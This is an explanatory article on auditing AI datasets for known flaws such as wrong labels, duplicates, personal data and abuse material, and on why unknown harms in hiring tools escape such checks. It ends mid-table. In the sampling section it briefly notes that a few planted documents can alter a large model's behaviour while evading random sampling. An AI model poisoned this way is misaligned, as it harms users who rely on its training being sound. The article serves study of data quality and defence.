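# Auditing AI training data for known flaws, and how it differs from looking for unknown harms

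## What a data audit examines, and what it leaves out

A data audit is a systematic check of a dataset against stated criteria. The dataset is usually one that developers use to train or test an AI system. The criteria specify particular faults, such as wrong labels, groups of people who hardly appear, illegal images, or text copied without a licence. Auditors search for each fault and record how often they find it.

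The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim review by 75 experts, briefly describes what data audits have found. In the web text and images used to train modern systems, auditors found copyrighted works, hateful memes, malign stereotypes, sexually explicit pictures and child abuse material. They also found that some populations, regions and languages barely appear. The New York Times cited one data audit heavily in its copyright suit against OpenAI. The newest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), treats auditing much more broadly than dataset review, as formal review of a model's performance and impacts or of an organisation's compliance with standards.

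What makes something an audit, and not just a look around? Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, define auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an entity, evaluating it and passing the results to the people concerned. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, add that an audit needs a named target and "articulated expectations" to measure it against. (Independence is looser than it sounds. The auditors may work for the same company, so long as they sit apart from the team that built the system.)

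The expectations matter most for what follows, because an auditor has to decide what counts as a fault before counting any. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024), a guide for smaller development teams, uses "data auditing" more loosely, to mean developers reading through their own dataset at many stages of its making. This is good advice, and the guide attributes many faulty datasets to people skipping it. But reading without criteria is exploration, and it becomes an audit only once the reader writes down what would count as wrong and checks for it.

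### How data move through a system

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules, so the history of those examples matters. For a language model, the kind behind chatbots, developers mostly start with copies of the public web. Longpre and colleagues describe Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, as the base ingredient of most text collections. Developers then add books, computer code, court opinions and scientific papers.

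Developers next filter the pages by language, remove duplicates and discard junk using crude rules, such as dropping any document of fewer than five words. They may also run software that flags toxic text. A filter can accidentally remove a community's writing, and someone who inspects only the finished dataset may never learn that writing had been collected.

Some data also need labelling, which means that a person attaches an answer to each example, such as "dog" for a photo or "tumour" for a scan. This takes a lot of work, and people make mistakes or disagree.

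Training begins with pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A language model learns at this stage by predicting the next word, which gives it broad knowledge but no specific purpose. Post-training gives it a purpose, using much smaller datasets: example answers, pairs of answers with the better one marked (preference data), and rewards for correct solutions in subjects like mathematics.

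Testing uses data too. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with recorded answers, and some benchmarks contain false labels, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. There is therefore as much reason to audit benchmarks as training data. Once people are using the system, developers gather their feedback and update it, which brings new data into the earlier stages.

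*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish players who were current employees in the role (at least 50 positive examples) from random profiles in its database (the negative examples). The model then scored each new applicant between 0 and 1, and anyone below 0.5 got a "do not recommend".

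The negative label was given to random profiles of people whom nobody had judged unfit for the job. An auditor who compared each label with the dataset's own definition would find no errors, even if some of those people would have been excellent at the work. An audit for label errors looks for labels that are wrong by the dataset's own categories, and it takes those categories as given.

### Data, behaviour and effects

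An auditor can examine the data, the behaviour of the trained model, or the effects on people. Birhane and colleagues found roughly this split when they sorted 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022. Most of the studies were audits of products and models. Only 15 abstracts in the sample described audits of the effects on people, which Birhane and colleagues call "ecosystem" audits.

The data show what the examples contain, where they came from, who is missing, and how much care the developers took, but they are weaker evidence of how the trained model behaves. Cen and Alur (2024) stress in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that one training set can produce many different models, depending on the model's design and the learning procedure. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues give the example of a hiring system. The same dataset can yield a model that discriminates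 by race or gender and one that doesn't, so an auditor who has only the dataset will struggle to tell which one the employer is using.

A behavioural audit avoids this problem by giving inputs to the finished system and recording what it does. An auditor might send a hiring model the same CV twice under different names. Cen and colleagues compare this to crash-testing a car. The audit provides evidence about the system in use, but not about what the developers intended or whether they were careless.

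An automated hiring tool can undergo the bias audit required by New York City law without anyone examining its training data. Local Law 144, in force since 2023, forbids employers to use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, as well as impact ratios, which compare each group's rate with that of the most selected group. As Cen and Alur describe the rules, auditors should normally calculate these figures from records of the tool's actual use.

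Effects on people are the hardest of the three to see, because they often extend beyond any one system. At pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues could follow the same applicants across employers, which almost nobody outside such a company can do. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a "do not recommend" from all ten, more than would be expected if the ten decisions were independent. Neither testing one employer's model nor checking its training examples could have revealed this. To find such effects, an auditor has to follow people or ask them, as an impact assessment does when it examines whom a system may affect and how.

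### Known flaws and unknown harms

A known flaw is a fault that already has a criterion and a test when the audit begins. An unknown harm is a harmful behaviour or effect that nobody had listed, and so nobody had a test for, until someone noticed it.

Suppose a company trains a hiring model on old CVs, each marked "hired" or "rejected". Somebody's finger slipped, and the CV of a woman who has worked there for six years carries the mark "rejected". An auditor can plan for that before seeing a single file. The criterion is that the mark must match what happened, the test is to compare the CVs with the payroll, and the result is an error rate. The auditor doesn't need to know which CVs are wrong, or even whether any are. (Counting of this sort also makes statistical sampling possible, which is much of the appeal.)

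Now suppose the company starts using the model, and some people stop applying because they hear that software will screen them. Nothing in the old CVs is wrong, and the people who stay away don't submit a CV, so an auditor can't find them in the training data or test the model on their applications.

A 2023 Pew Research Center survey hinted that this could happen. About two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions, a figure cited in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026). But what people tell pollsters can differ from what they do when they see a job advert, and the experimental results are mixed. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci ran two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs and found that using AI narrowed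 the gap between men and women in completing applications. Their survey evidence suggests this was because women expected less bias from the software than from human evaluators.

A later experiment found nearly the reverse. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs to a recorded interview that AI would assess, a live online interview, or no interview. The AI-assessed interview cut the share who continued their application by about 53%, and it deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most. The two results can both be right, since the tools and hiring processes differed, but they make it hard to believe that an auditor could have predicted the effect from a desk review alone.

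The applicants' records wouldn't have helped much either. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied a recruitment platform that invited applicants to a 30-to-40-minute interview with an AI system, and 75% of those invited never completed it. CV quality, education, experience and gender together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out, so someone with every applicant's CV could barely have predicted who would leave. Some applicants may have disliked giving up half an hour, and the experiment had no human interview of the same length for comparison.

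A flaw is "known" if auditors have a criterion for identifying it, however serious it is. Child abuse images are about the worst thing a dataset can contain, and they are a known flaw because auditors have a clear criterion for them and tools such as PhotoDNA that help detect them, though imperfectly. A misspelled street name is also a known flaw. Unknown harms may be trivial or ruinous, but nobody can rank them by severity until someone notices them.

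An unknown harm can also become a known one. Two of the audit stages that Birhane and colleagues describe show how. "Harms discovery" means finding out what to audit for, for instance from the complaints of people a system has hurt. "Standards identification" turns such a complaint into a requirement that a system can meet or fail. Once someone has written a test for that requirement, later auditors can add it to their checks.

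A recent example from hiring dates from November 2026. Applicants now often use AI to write their cover letters, and employers use AI to read them. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of writing tool alone changes an applicant's chances. Eleven models wrote letters for the same 500 candidates, fifty for each of ten jobs, and nine models scored the results. Letters from the two small models that run free on a laptop tended to score worst. In the worst pairing of tools, about two of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of the tool that wrote the letter. A few years ago, few people would have included an applicant's choice of chatbot on a list of hiring harms. The harm now has a name and a measure, and Pagan and colleagues designed their procedure so that others could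 repeat it on newer models.

That procedure needs working models, though, and searching a training file can't replace it. Similarly, an employer can now test for the effect that keeps some applicants away, but only by randomly assigning real applicants. So a data audit may be unable to detect a harm even after the harm is known.

### Three views of where to look

People who want to catch harm early disagree about how much the data can reveal. Some think auditors should check the data against a list of known flaws, since those checks give definite answers and developers can fix any flaws found before training. Others think auditors should examine what the system does and what happens to people, since that is where any harm occurs. A third group thinks researchers should predict what the data will teach a model, including things that no list mentions and no single example shows. Longpre and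 colleagues lean slightly toward this third view when they recommend exploring a dataset to predict how the model will behave.

Plenty of people hold more than one of these views, and the methods can work together. The real disagreement is over three questions.

- Do data that pass an audit yield a harmless model? If they mostly do, the list deserves most of the effort.
- Does finding the cause of a harm require the data? An auditor may catch a hiring model marking down women by testing it, and still not know whether the CVs, the labels or the post-training caused it.
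- Can outside auditors check data that they are not shown? Companies usually limit what they disclose about their training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security and sometimes in ways that can conceal the use of unlicensed work.

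## Why known flaws are easier to check

People who want auditors to work from a list of known flaws have a good practical argument. A named flaw turns each item in a dataset into a yes-or-no question, such as "does this CV's mark match the payroll?" Because a finished dataset is finite and fixed, an auditor can draw items at random, count the flawed ones and estimate the rate for the whole dataset, with a margin of error. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the check. If the developers then fix the flaw, a fresh sample will show whether the rate fell.

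Fixing the data can also help many models at once. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web that people had downloaded more than two million times. They argue that it may be more effective to tackle the "root" than the "leaves", by which they mean the many models that developers train on the same data. (The copies already downloaded stay as they are, of course.)

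Now suppose somebody asks the auditor to find anything harmful about a company's old CVs. It isn't clear what to sample. The auditor can read CVs at random, but the harm might lie in how the company chose them, or in who never applied. Nobody has a list of all possible harms, so there is no rate to estimate. There is also no obvious point to stop. If 3,000 CVs turn up nothing, the auditor has learned only about the problems they would recognise, and a colleague with different experience might find one in the first ten.

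Medicine has a similar difficulty. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical evidence, warns that detecting no side effects in a trial does not show that a treatment has none. It tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness is much harder to quantify than the number of patients, unless the researchers were looking for something in particular.

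### What a random sample can show

Let p be the share of items that have the flaw. A single random item is clean with probability 1 − p, and n random items are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance of seeing at least one flawed item in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one item in a thousand is flawed, 3,000 checks give a chance of 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

If the sample is random and much smaller than the dataset, 3,000 checks are as informative about a billion items as about a million, because the formula doesn't include the dataset's size. This is a large part of the case for using a list of known flaws, since nobody could afford to have people read a billion items.

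A check that finds no flaws is also informative, because it puts an upper limit on the likely flaw rate. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on planning small medical trials, derives this limit by finding the flaw rate p at which a sample of n items would have only a 5% chance of containing no flaws. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An auditor who checks 3,000 items and finds no flaws can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

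If the auditor finds 60 flawed items in the 3,000, the estimated flaw rate is 2%. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which here comes to half a percentage point, so the true rate is probably between 1.5% and 2.5%. Halving that margin requires checking four times as many items.

Even a low flaw rate can mean many flawed items in a large dataset. If a sample of 3,000 images from CommonPool contained no flaws, the flaw rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 12.8 million of the dataset's 12.8 billion images. That might be acceptable for misspelled captions, but the sample would give no reassurance about child abuse images.

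### Why most alarms are false when a flaw is rare

Software can check every item, but it makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of flawed items it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean items it does not flag.

If a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity checks a million items, of which 0.1% are flawed, it flags 900 of the 1,000 flawed items. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 clean ones, which is 9,990 false alarms. Only about 8% of the 10,890 alarms are correct. The detector isn't especially bad, but there are so many clean items that a 1% error rate on them produces far more false alarms than there are flawed items.

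The table shows results for the same detector at other flaw rates, and how many randomly chosen items a person would need to check by hand for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flawed item.

| True flaw rate | Random checks needed | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 0.9% |
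| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 0.009% |

Auditors who know how often a detector errs can work backwards from its alarms to the true rate. Call the true rate r, the share of items flagged a, the sensitivity Se and the specificity Sp. Alarms come from flawed items that the detector catches and clean items that it flags by mistake, so

a = Se × r + (1 − Sp) × (1 − r)

Collecting the terms in r gives a = (Se + Sp − 1) × r + (1 − Sp), and therefore

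r = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers. In the example above, the detector flags 1.089% of items, and the formula returns (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89, which is the correct 0.1%.

But this works only if the auditor knows the specificity precisely. Suppose the auditor believes it is 99.1% when it is 99%. The formula then gives a flaw rate of 0.21%, more than double the true rate. If the auditor believes it is 98.9%, the formula gives a negative rate. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 clean items checked by hand, and someone who had checked 38,000 random items by hand could estimate the flaw rate without the detector.

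*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is small, as it is for a detector that misses most flaws. With 20% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the denominator is 0.19, so any error in the numerator grows about fivefold. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that caught roughly a fifth of the fault patterns in an automated transaction system. The judge reported no faults in one set of conversations, and the paper concludes that a near-zero count from such a judge reveals almost nothing about the true rate.

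For rare flaws, though, false alarms usually distort the estimate more than misses do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong and nearly doubles the estimate, while missing 10% of violations lowers it by only 10%. Pinterest therefore tunes its AI labeller mainly to avoid false alarms, and treats any sudden rise in the estimate as suspect until people have reviewed it.

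Developers building training data run into this as well. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) gives the example of software that looks for web pages in a rare language. In testing, the software has 99% precision (the share of its detections that are right), finds 99% of the pages it should and wrongly flags only one page in 10,000. If 10,000 of the web's 100 billion pages are in the language, the software finds 9,900 of them along with about 10 million pages in other languages, so its precision on the real web is about 0.1%. Precision was much higher in testing because the rare language made up a far larger share of the test set than of the web. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a pipeline for preparing pre-training data in many languages, reports the same mismatch and recommends a further filter that keeps only pages containing words distinctive of the language.

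Auditors often use software to find likely matches and then have people check them. Hong and colleagues took a random sample of 12.8 million items, 0.1% of CommonPool, and searched the text in the images for words such as "resume" and "cover letter". They found 3,770 matches, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. After they removed illegible, irrelevant and obviously fake documents, 805 remained. They could match 168 of these to a real person's online presence, and from those they estimated that the full dataset holds between 136,000 and 200,000 such images.

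The confirmed résumés amount to about 13 per million items. The search made the audit possible, since an auditor who looked at 3,000 random images would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one résumé. Human review removed the false alarms, but nobody reviewed the millions of images that the search didn't match, so the estimate is a lower bound. To learn how many résumés the search missed, an auditor would have to sample the unmatched images too.

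### Checking that a repair worked

A sample shows roughly how common a flaw is but doesn't locate most of the flawed items. If 60 of 3,000 sampled CVs carry the wrong mark and the company holds a million CVs, then nearly 20,000 more are probably marked wrong, and these have to be found before they can be fixed.

Developers sometimes withdraw a dataset instead of trying to fix it. Biderman and Scheirer (2020), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, describe the case of Tiny Images, a set of 80 million pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. Outside researchers found racial and misogynistic slurs among its categories, as well as sexual images taken without consent. Its creators withdrew the whole dataset, saying that it was too large, and the pictures too small, for people to inspect properly. Biderman and Scheirer would prefer that developers publish revisions with a record of what they removed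 and why, though they accept that a revision may leave some problems behind.

If the developers try to fix the flaw, the auditor can ask the same yes-or-no question again. CommonPool's creators used software to find faces so that the download tool could blur them. Hong and colleagues tested this by running a different face detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. Rekognition found faces in 1,445 images where the creators' software had found none. People checked those images and confirmed real human faces in 854. Across the full dataset, that comes to between 100 million and 119 million images with faces that the tool would leave unblurred.

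Most of those faces were small, and some images probably contained faces that both programs missed. Still, the check shows clearly whether the repair worked, and the creators can run it again after improving the blurring. There isn't an equivalent check for "we have removed everything harmful", because there is no fixed question to repeat in each round.

### What the argument takes for granted

Checking for a known flaw assumes that people agree on what counts as one. In the résumé audit, auditors counted only documents they could match to a real person online. If they had counted every plausible résumé, their estimate would have been nearly five times as large, since 805 documents passed that looser test. Both criteria are reasonable, but a margin of error accounts for chance in sampling, not for disagreement over which criterion to use.

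An auditor also needs to know a dataset's intended use to judge whether one of its properties is a flaw. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Auditing the quality of datasets used in algorithmic decision-making systems* (2022) gives the example of a dataset that contains only women, which would suit a tool for cervical cancer but be a poor basis for allocating hospital beds. Even a written rule leaves borderline cases. At Pinterest, expert reviewers typically find that the AI labeller's false alarms are borderline under the policy and rarely innocent content.

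The sample also has to be random, which is difficult because CommonPool is published as a table of links, and anyone who wants the images has to download them from the web. All of the links worked when the dataset was built in 2023, but by April 2025, 21.4% of those in Hong and colleagues' sample failed. Links whose captions mentioned credit cards failed slightly more often than average, and those whose captions mentioned résumés failed much less often. An auditor can therefore draw a random sample of links and still end up with a skewed sample of images. The dataset is finite, as the argument requires, but the images available from it change over time.

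Reviewers must also be able to recognise the flaw in a single item, but some flaws, such as the absence of a group of people, exist only in the dataset as a whole.

Very rare flaws are the hardest to find by sampling. If one item in a million is flawed, 3,000 random checks have a 0.3% chance of finding any. Auditors can improve the odds by sampling suspicious items more heavily. Pinterest does this with risk scores from its existing safety software. Items with high scores are more likely to be sampled but count for less in the estimate, so an item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much. This lets reviewers see many more violations without biasing the overall estimate. If the scores are poor, however, few violations enter the sample, and the ones with low scores carry so much weight that the margin of error widens.

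Such scores help little with a flaw that somebody has tried to hide. A few planted documents can change a large model's behaviour, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them.

Biderman and Scheirer suggest auditing datasets with "smoke testing", a software engineering practice in which a quick set of tests can expose serious faults without covering everything. Auditors would search for obvious problems such as hate speech and pornography, and look at which websites supplied the data. This modest goal seems about right for very large collections. A quick check can reveal a problem, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that the data is sound.

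### What a standard list contains

ETSI's *Data Solutions (DATA); Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) is the most recent attempt by a standards body to write a list that auditors can check data against. ETSI is a European standards organisation, and its report defines 18 metrics, nearly all with a formula and a small worked example. The table sorts them by what an auditor needs in order to calculate them.

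| What the auditor needs | Metrics |
|---|---|
| The dataset and some rules about its contents | Completeness, consistency, redundancy, uniqueness, precision, anonymity |
| True or reference values to compare with | Accuracy, label quality, measurement bias, reliability, integrity |
| A choice of groups or categories | Coverage, representation bias |
| Records of how people store, process and use the data | Timeliness, availability, lineage, traceability, confidentiality |

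Most of the formulas are simple proportions. Completeness is the share of expected values that are present, so a table with 22 of its 25 values filled in scores 88%. Label quality is the share of labels that match an expert's answer. Anonymity depends on the smallest group of people who share the same identifying details, such as age and postcode. If someone's details are unique, the group has one member and the risk of identifying that person is 100%.

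Having formulas helps, because two auditors who use the same one can at least compare results. But ETSI leaves many of the choices to the auditor. In one example, a customer list has five records, and three of them share an email address. Counting by email address, ETSI finds that 40% of the records are redundant. One of the three has a different phone number, though, so an auditor who also required phone numbers to match would get 20%. (ETSI's formulas for redundancy and for the duplicate rate under "uniqueness" are the same, so a dataset with duplicates loses marks twice.)

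The report sets few pass marks and gives no margins of error. In its example of measuring accuracy, an auditor weighs ten random products from a warehouse and finds that six match their listed weight, for a score of 60%. With only ten products, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%, so the company's records could be mostly wrong or mostly right.

ETSI also tried the metrics on a well-known extract from the 1994 US census, which researchers use to train models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The dataset scored 100% for coverage because all five racial categories appear in it, though one person in each category would have been enough for that score. It also scored 100% for its labels, because ETSI checked the 153 people with capital gains above $50,000 and found that all of them were labelled as higher income. This single rule left more than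 99.5% of the 32,561 training records unchecked, and the people it did cover had incomes that were unusually easy to infer.

ETSI acknowledges that the true accuracy of data such as self-reported incomes is often impossible to calculate, because someone would have to compare the incomes with tax records. It describes its metrics as groundwork for a formal specification and recommends that future work develop standard test methods. Markovic (2026) reports in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that the group behind the report has already built a free tool that scores any dataset on all 18 metrics. The tool can calculate the share of correct labels, but someone still has to find out which labels are correct.

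## Finding wrong labels and duplicated examples

Most datasets are too large for people to check every label, so researchers use a model to choose which ones people should check first. If a model trained to tell dogs from foxes assigns a very high probability to "dog" for a photo labelled "fox", somebody should probably look at the photo.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed a widely used version of this idea in *Confident Learning*. It needs only the existing labels and a model's predicted probabilities, so it works for images, text or sound. The predictions have to be out-of-sample, meaning that each comes from a model that wasn't trained on that item, because a model can memorise its training labels, including wrong ones. One way to do this is to split the dataset into four parts, train on three and predict the fourth, then repeat until every part has been predicted.

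### Confident learning on eight pages

Suppose an archive holds eight scanned pages, four labelled "letter" and four labelled "memo". For each page, a model estimates the probability of each label.

| Page | Given label | Probability of letter | Probability of memo | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | letter | 0.95 | 0.05 | letter |
| B | letter | 0.90 | 0.10 | letter |
| C | letter | 0.85 | 0.15 | letter |
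| D | letter | 0.10 | 0.90 | memo |
| E | memo | 0.25 | 0.75 | memo |
| F | memo | 0.30 | 0.70 | memo |
| G | memo | 0.45 | 0.55 | not counted |
| H | memo | 0.60 | 0.40 | not counted |

The last column depends on a threshold for each class, which is the average probability of that class among the pages that carry its label. For letters this is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.70, and for memos it is (0.75 + 0.70 + 0.55 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.60. A page counts as a likely letter if its probability of being a letter is at least 0.70, and as a likely memo if its probability of being a memo is at least 0.60. (With more classes a page can pass several thresholds, and it then goes to the class with the highest probability.)

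Models often give higher probabilities to some classes than to others, and a separate threshold for each class allows for that. The model's top guess for page H is "letter", at 0.60, so a rule based only on the top guess would call the label wrong. But 0.60 is low for a letter in this archive, so the method leaves the page out of the count.

The next step is to count given labels against likely ones.

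| | Likely letter | Likely memo |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "letter" | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled "memo" | 0 | 2 |

The method counted only two of the four pages labelled "memo", so it scales that row up to 0 and 4. It then estimates that one label in eight, or 12.5%, is wrong.

To decide which one, it ranks the pages by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. Page D scores 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, page H scores −0.20 and page G scores +0.10. With one expected error, only page D, which has the lowest score, goes to a human reviewer, who reads it and decides whether the label is wrong.

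The probabilities needn't be very accurate. Page D would still be a suspect if the model gave it only a 65% chance of being a memo. Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under fairly demanding conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. Every item must have one true label. The chance of a mistake must depend only on that true label, so leopard photos can get the label "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but every leopard photo must have the same chance of getting each label. Real letters must also get the label "letter" more often than memos do.

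*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes another method, which tracks the model's scores during training. In the paper's example, a photo of a bird is labelled "dog". Training on that photo pushes the model towards "dog", but training on all the correctly labelled birds pushes it towards "bird", so its score for "bird" is higher for much of the training. After each pass through the data, the method subtracts the highest score for any other label from the score for the given one. The average of these differences is the area under the margin, and a low value suggests a wrong label. To set the cut-off, Pleiss and colleagues move some random examples into an invented extra class, where every label is certain to be wrong, and use the value that 99% of them fall below. They also stop training about halfway, before the model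 memorises the difficult cases. They tested the method on image sets whose labels they had scrambled at random. When many labels were wrong, it found at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the examples it flagged were real errors. It did worse when few were wrong, and randomly scrambled labels are probably easier to detect than the mistakes people really make.

### Ten benchmarks in 2021

Wrong labels in test data cause correct predictions to be scored as errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to look for wrong labels in ten well-known benchmarks. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged label, except in the two largest sets, where only a sample was reviewed. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

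| Benchmark | Contents | Suspects that people confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photos, 10 classes | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photos, 100 classes | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photos of objects | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photos, 1,000 classes | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | quick sketches | 75% | 10.12% |
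| 20news | newsgroup posts | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 90% | 1.35% |

The average error rate was at least 3.3%. It could be higher because crowdworkers checked only the examples that confident learning had flagged. To find out what the method had missed, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, about half of them flagged. They found a problem with 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the others. Since unflagged images made up 89% of ImageNet, the benchmark's estimated error rate rose from 6% to nearly 20%. By the same figures, confident learning had caught only about a quarter of the errors.

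Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But the ranking changed sharply when Northcutt and colleagues scored the models only on the images whose labels people had corrected. NASNet, a large model, fell from first with the original labels to 29th with the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models seem to have learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes. Some of the reversal may come from the method, because a model closely related to ResNet-18 was used to flag the suspect labels and propose corrections. But a later audit using a different method found the same pattern.

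### Reading 400,000 pages

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, October 2026) reports an audit for which people checked every label. Researchers use RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned pages, to test whether a model can tell apart 16 types of document, such as invoices, letters and CVs. The pages come from papers that tobacco companies had to release in US litigation. Larson and Leach surveyed 34 papers that reported results on this task, and 23 of them used no other dataset for it. The best published accuracy is 98.8%.

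The dataset's creators never published definitions of the 16 categories, so the audit team had to write its own criteria for calling a label wrong, based on reading 1,000 pages from each category. Cheques, for example, made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so the team decided that they belonged under "budget". This choice seems sensible, but it affects which labels count as errors. If those shares hold for the whole dataset, about 950 cheques labelled "invoice" are errors under this rule, whereas the opposite rule would have counted about 2,200 labelled "budget" as errors.

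Seven undergraduate volunteers then spent about two years checking the pages in batches of 1,000. For each page, they answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether it met the criteria for its label. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" but only a sample of the "yes" answers, so the audit is more likely to have missed wrong labels than to have flagged correct ones.

| What the reviewers found | Share of pages |
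|---|---|
| The page fits none of the 16 categories | 5.17% |
| A different category is correct | 3.84% |
| The page fits its own category and at least one other | 1.49% |
| Nobody could settle whether the label is right | 0.98% |

The first three rows are the label errors, and they total about 10.5%. A model that scores 98.8% on such labels must be matching many of the wrong ones. The rate varied from 1.5% for CVs to 31.3% for letters. Of the letters that reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos.

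The team had to review every page to correct the dataset, but a sample would have given nearly the same error rate with 4% of the work. An earlier study by some of the same people sampled 16,000 training pages and put the error rate at 9.8%, counting pages with several valid labels. The full review found 10.45% for the training pages. The difference is slightly more than chance would explain, perhaps because reviewers get better at spotting odd cases as they read more of a category.

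### Duplicates, stamps and personal details

If a test page also appears in the training data, a model can recognise it without having learned what an invoice is. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages.

The audit counted two kinds of match: a second scan of the same page, and the same form or circular letter with different details filled in. Ordinary tools for finding duplicate images compare short digital fingerprints, which change when a scanner adds noise or someone fills in a form differently. The audit therefore used a slower method, in which software summarised the appearance of each page as 512 numbers and found the ten most similar training pages for every test page. It then accepted a pair as a match only if both the image details and the text were similar enough. On 1,472 pairs that the researchers had judged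 by hand, every match it accepted was real, and it found 83% of the real ones. The 35.2% figure is therefore probably too low, if two copies of a form count as duplicates. Larson and Leach argue that they should, because the task is to recognise the type of document and the layout reveals the type.

Duplicates were most common where companies used standard forms. Among product specifications, 82% of test pages had a match, compared with 2% among file folders. Shuffling the pages into new training and test sets wouldn't help, because the duplicates are spread evenly through the collection. Someone has to remove them or keep each group of duplicates in the same set.

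To check whether the high scores on the duplicated pages only meant that those pages were easier, Larson and Leach tested image models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP. These models scored about the same with or without the duplicated pages, while models that had trained on the dataset scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower without them. Some of that drop came from wrong labels, which were more common on the remaining pages. With corrected labels, the drop was 0.9 to 3.1 points.

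People had also stamped identification codes on about 92% of the pages to keep track of documents during the litigation. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to be of the same type, possibly because companies had filed them together. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on the codes alone, and it predicted the right category 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. The codes are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in this dataset but is unrelated to the intended task. When the researchers erased them from the test pages, the accuracy of one published model, Donut, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. Accuracy barely changed for models that had not been trained on the dataset, except on folder covers with little else printed on them.

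The audit also found sensitive personal data on 15,956 pages, or 4% of the dataset, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. Of four automatic detectors tested, the worst missed 30% of the documents with a Social Security number, and none could detect a home address or a place of birth. People therefore marked the details by hand, and software replaced each one with an invented value in a matching typeface, though the originals remain online. In a test on 445 CVs, the replacements didn't change any of a classifier's predictions.

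### What changed after the repairs

Larson and Leach retrained 13 models on pages with corrected labels and no codes. They tested the models on similarly repaired pages without duplicates, and also on 1,002 mostly newer documents from other sources. Here is the accuracy of four of the models, in per cent.

| Model | What it reads | RVL-CDIP, before | RVL-CDIP, after | Other documents, before | Other documents, after |
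|---|---|---|---|---|---|
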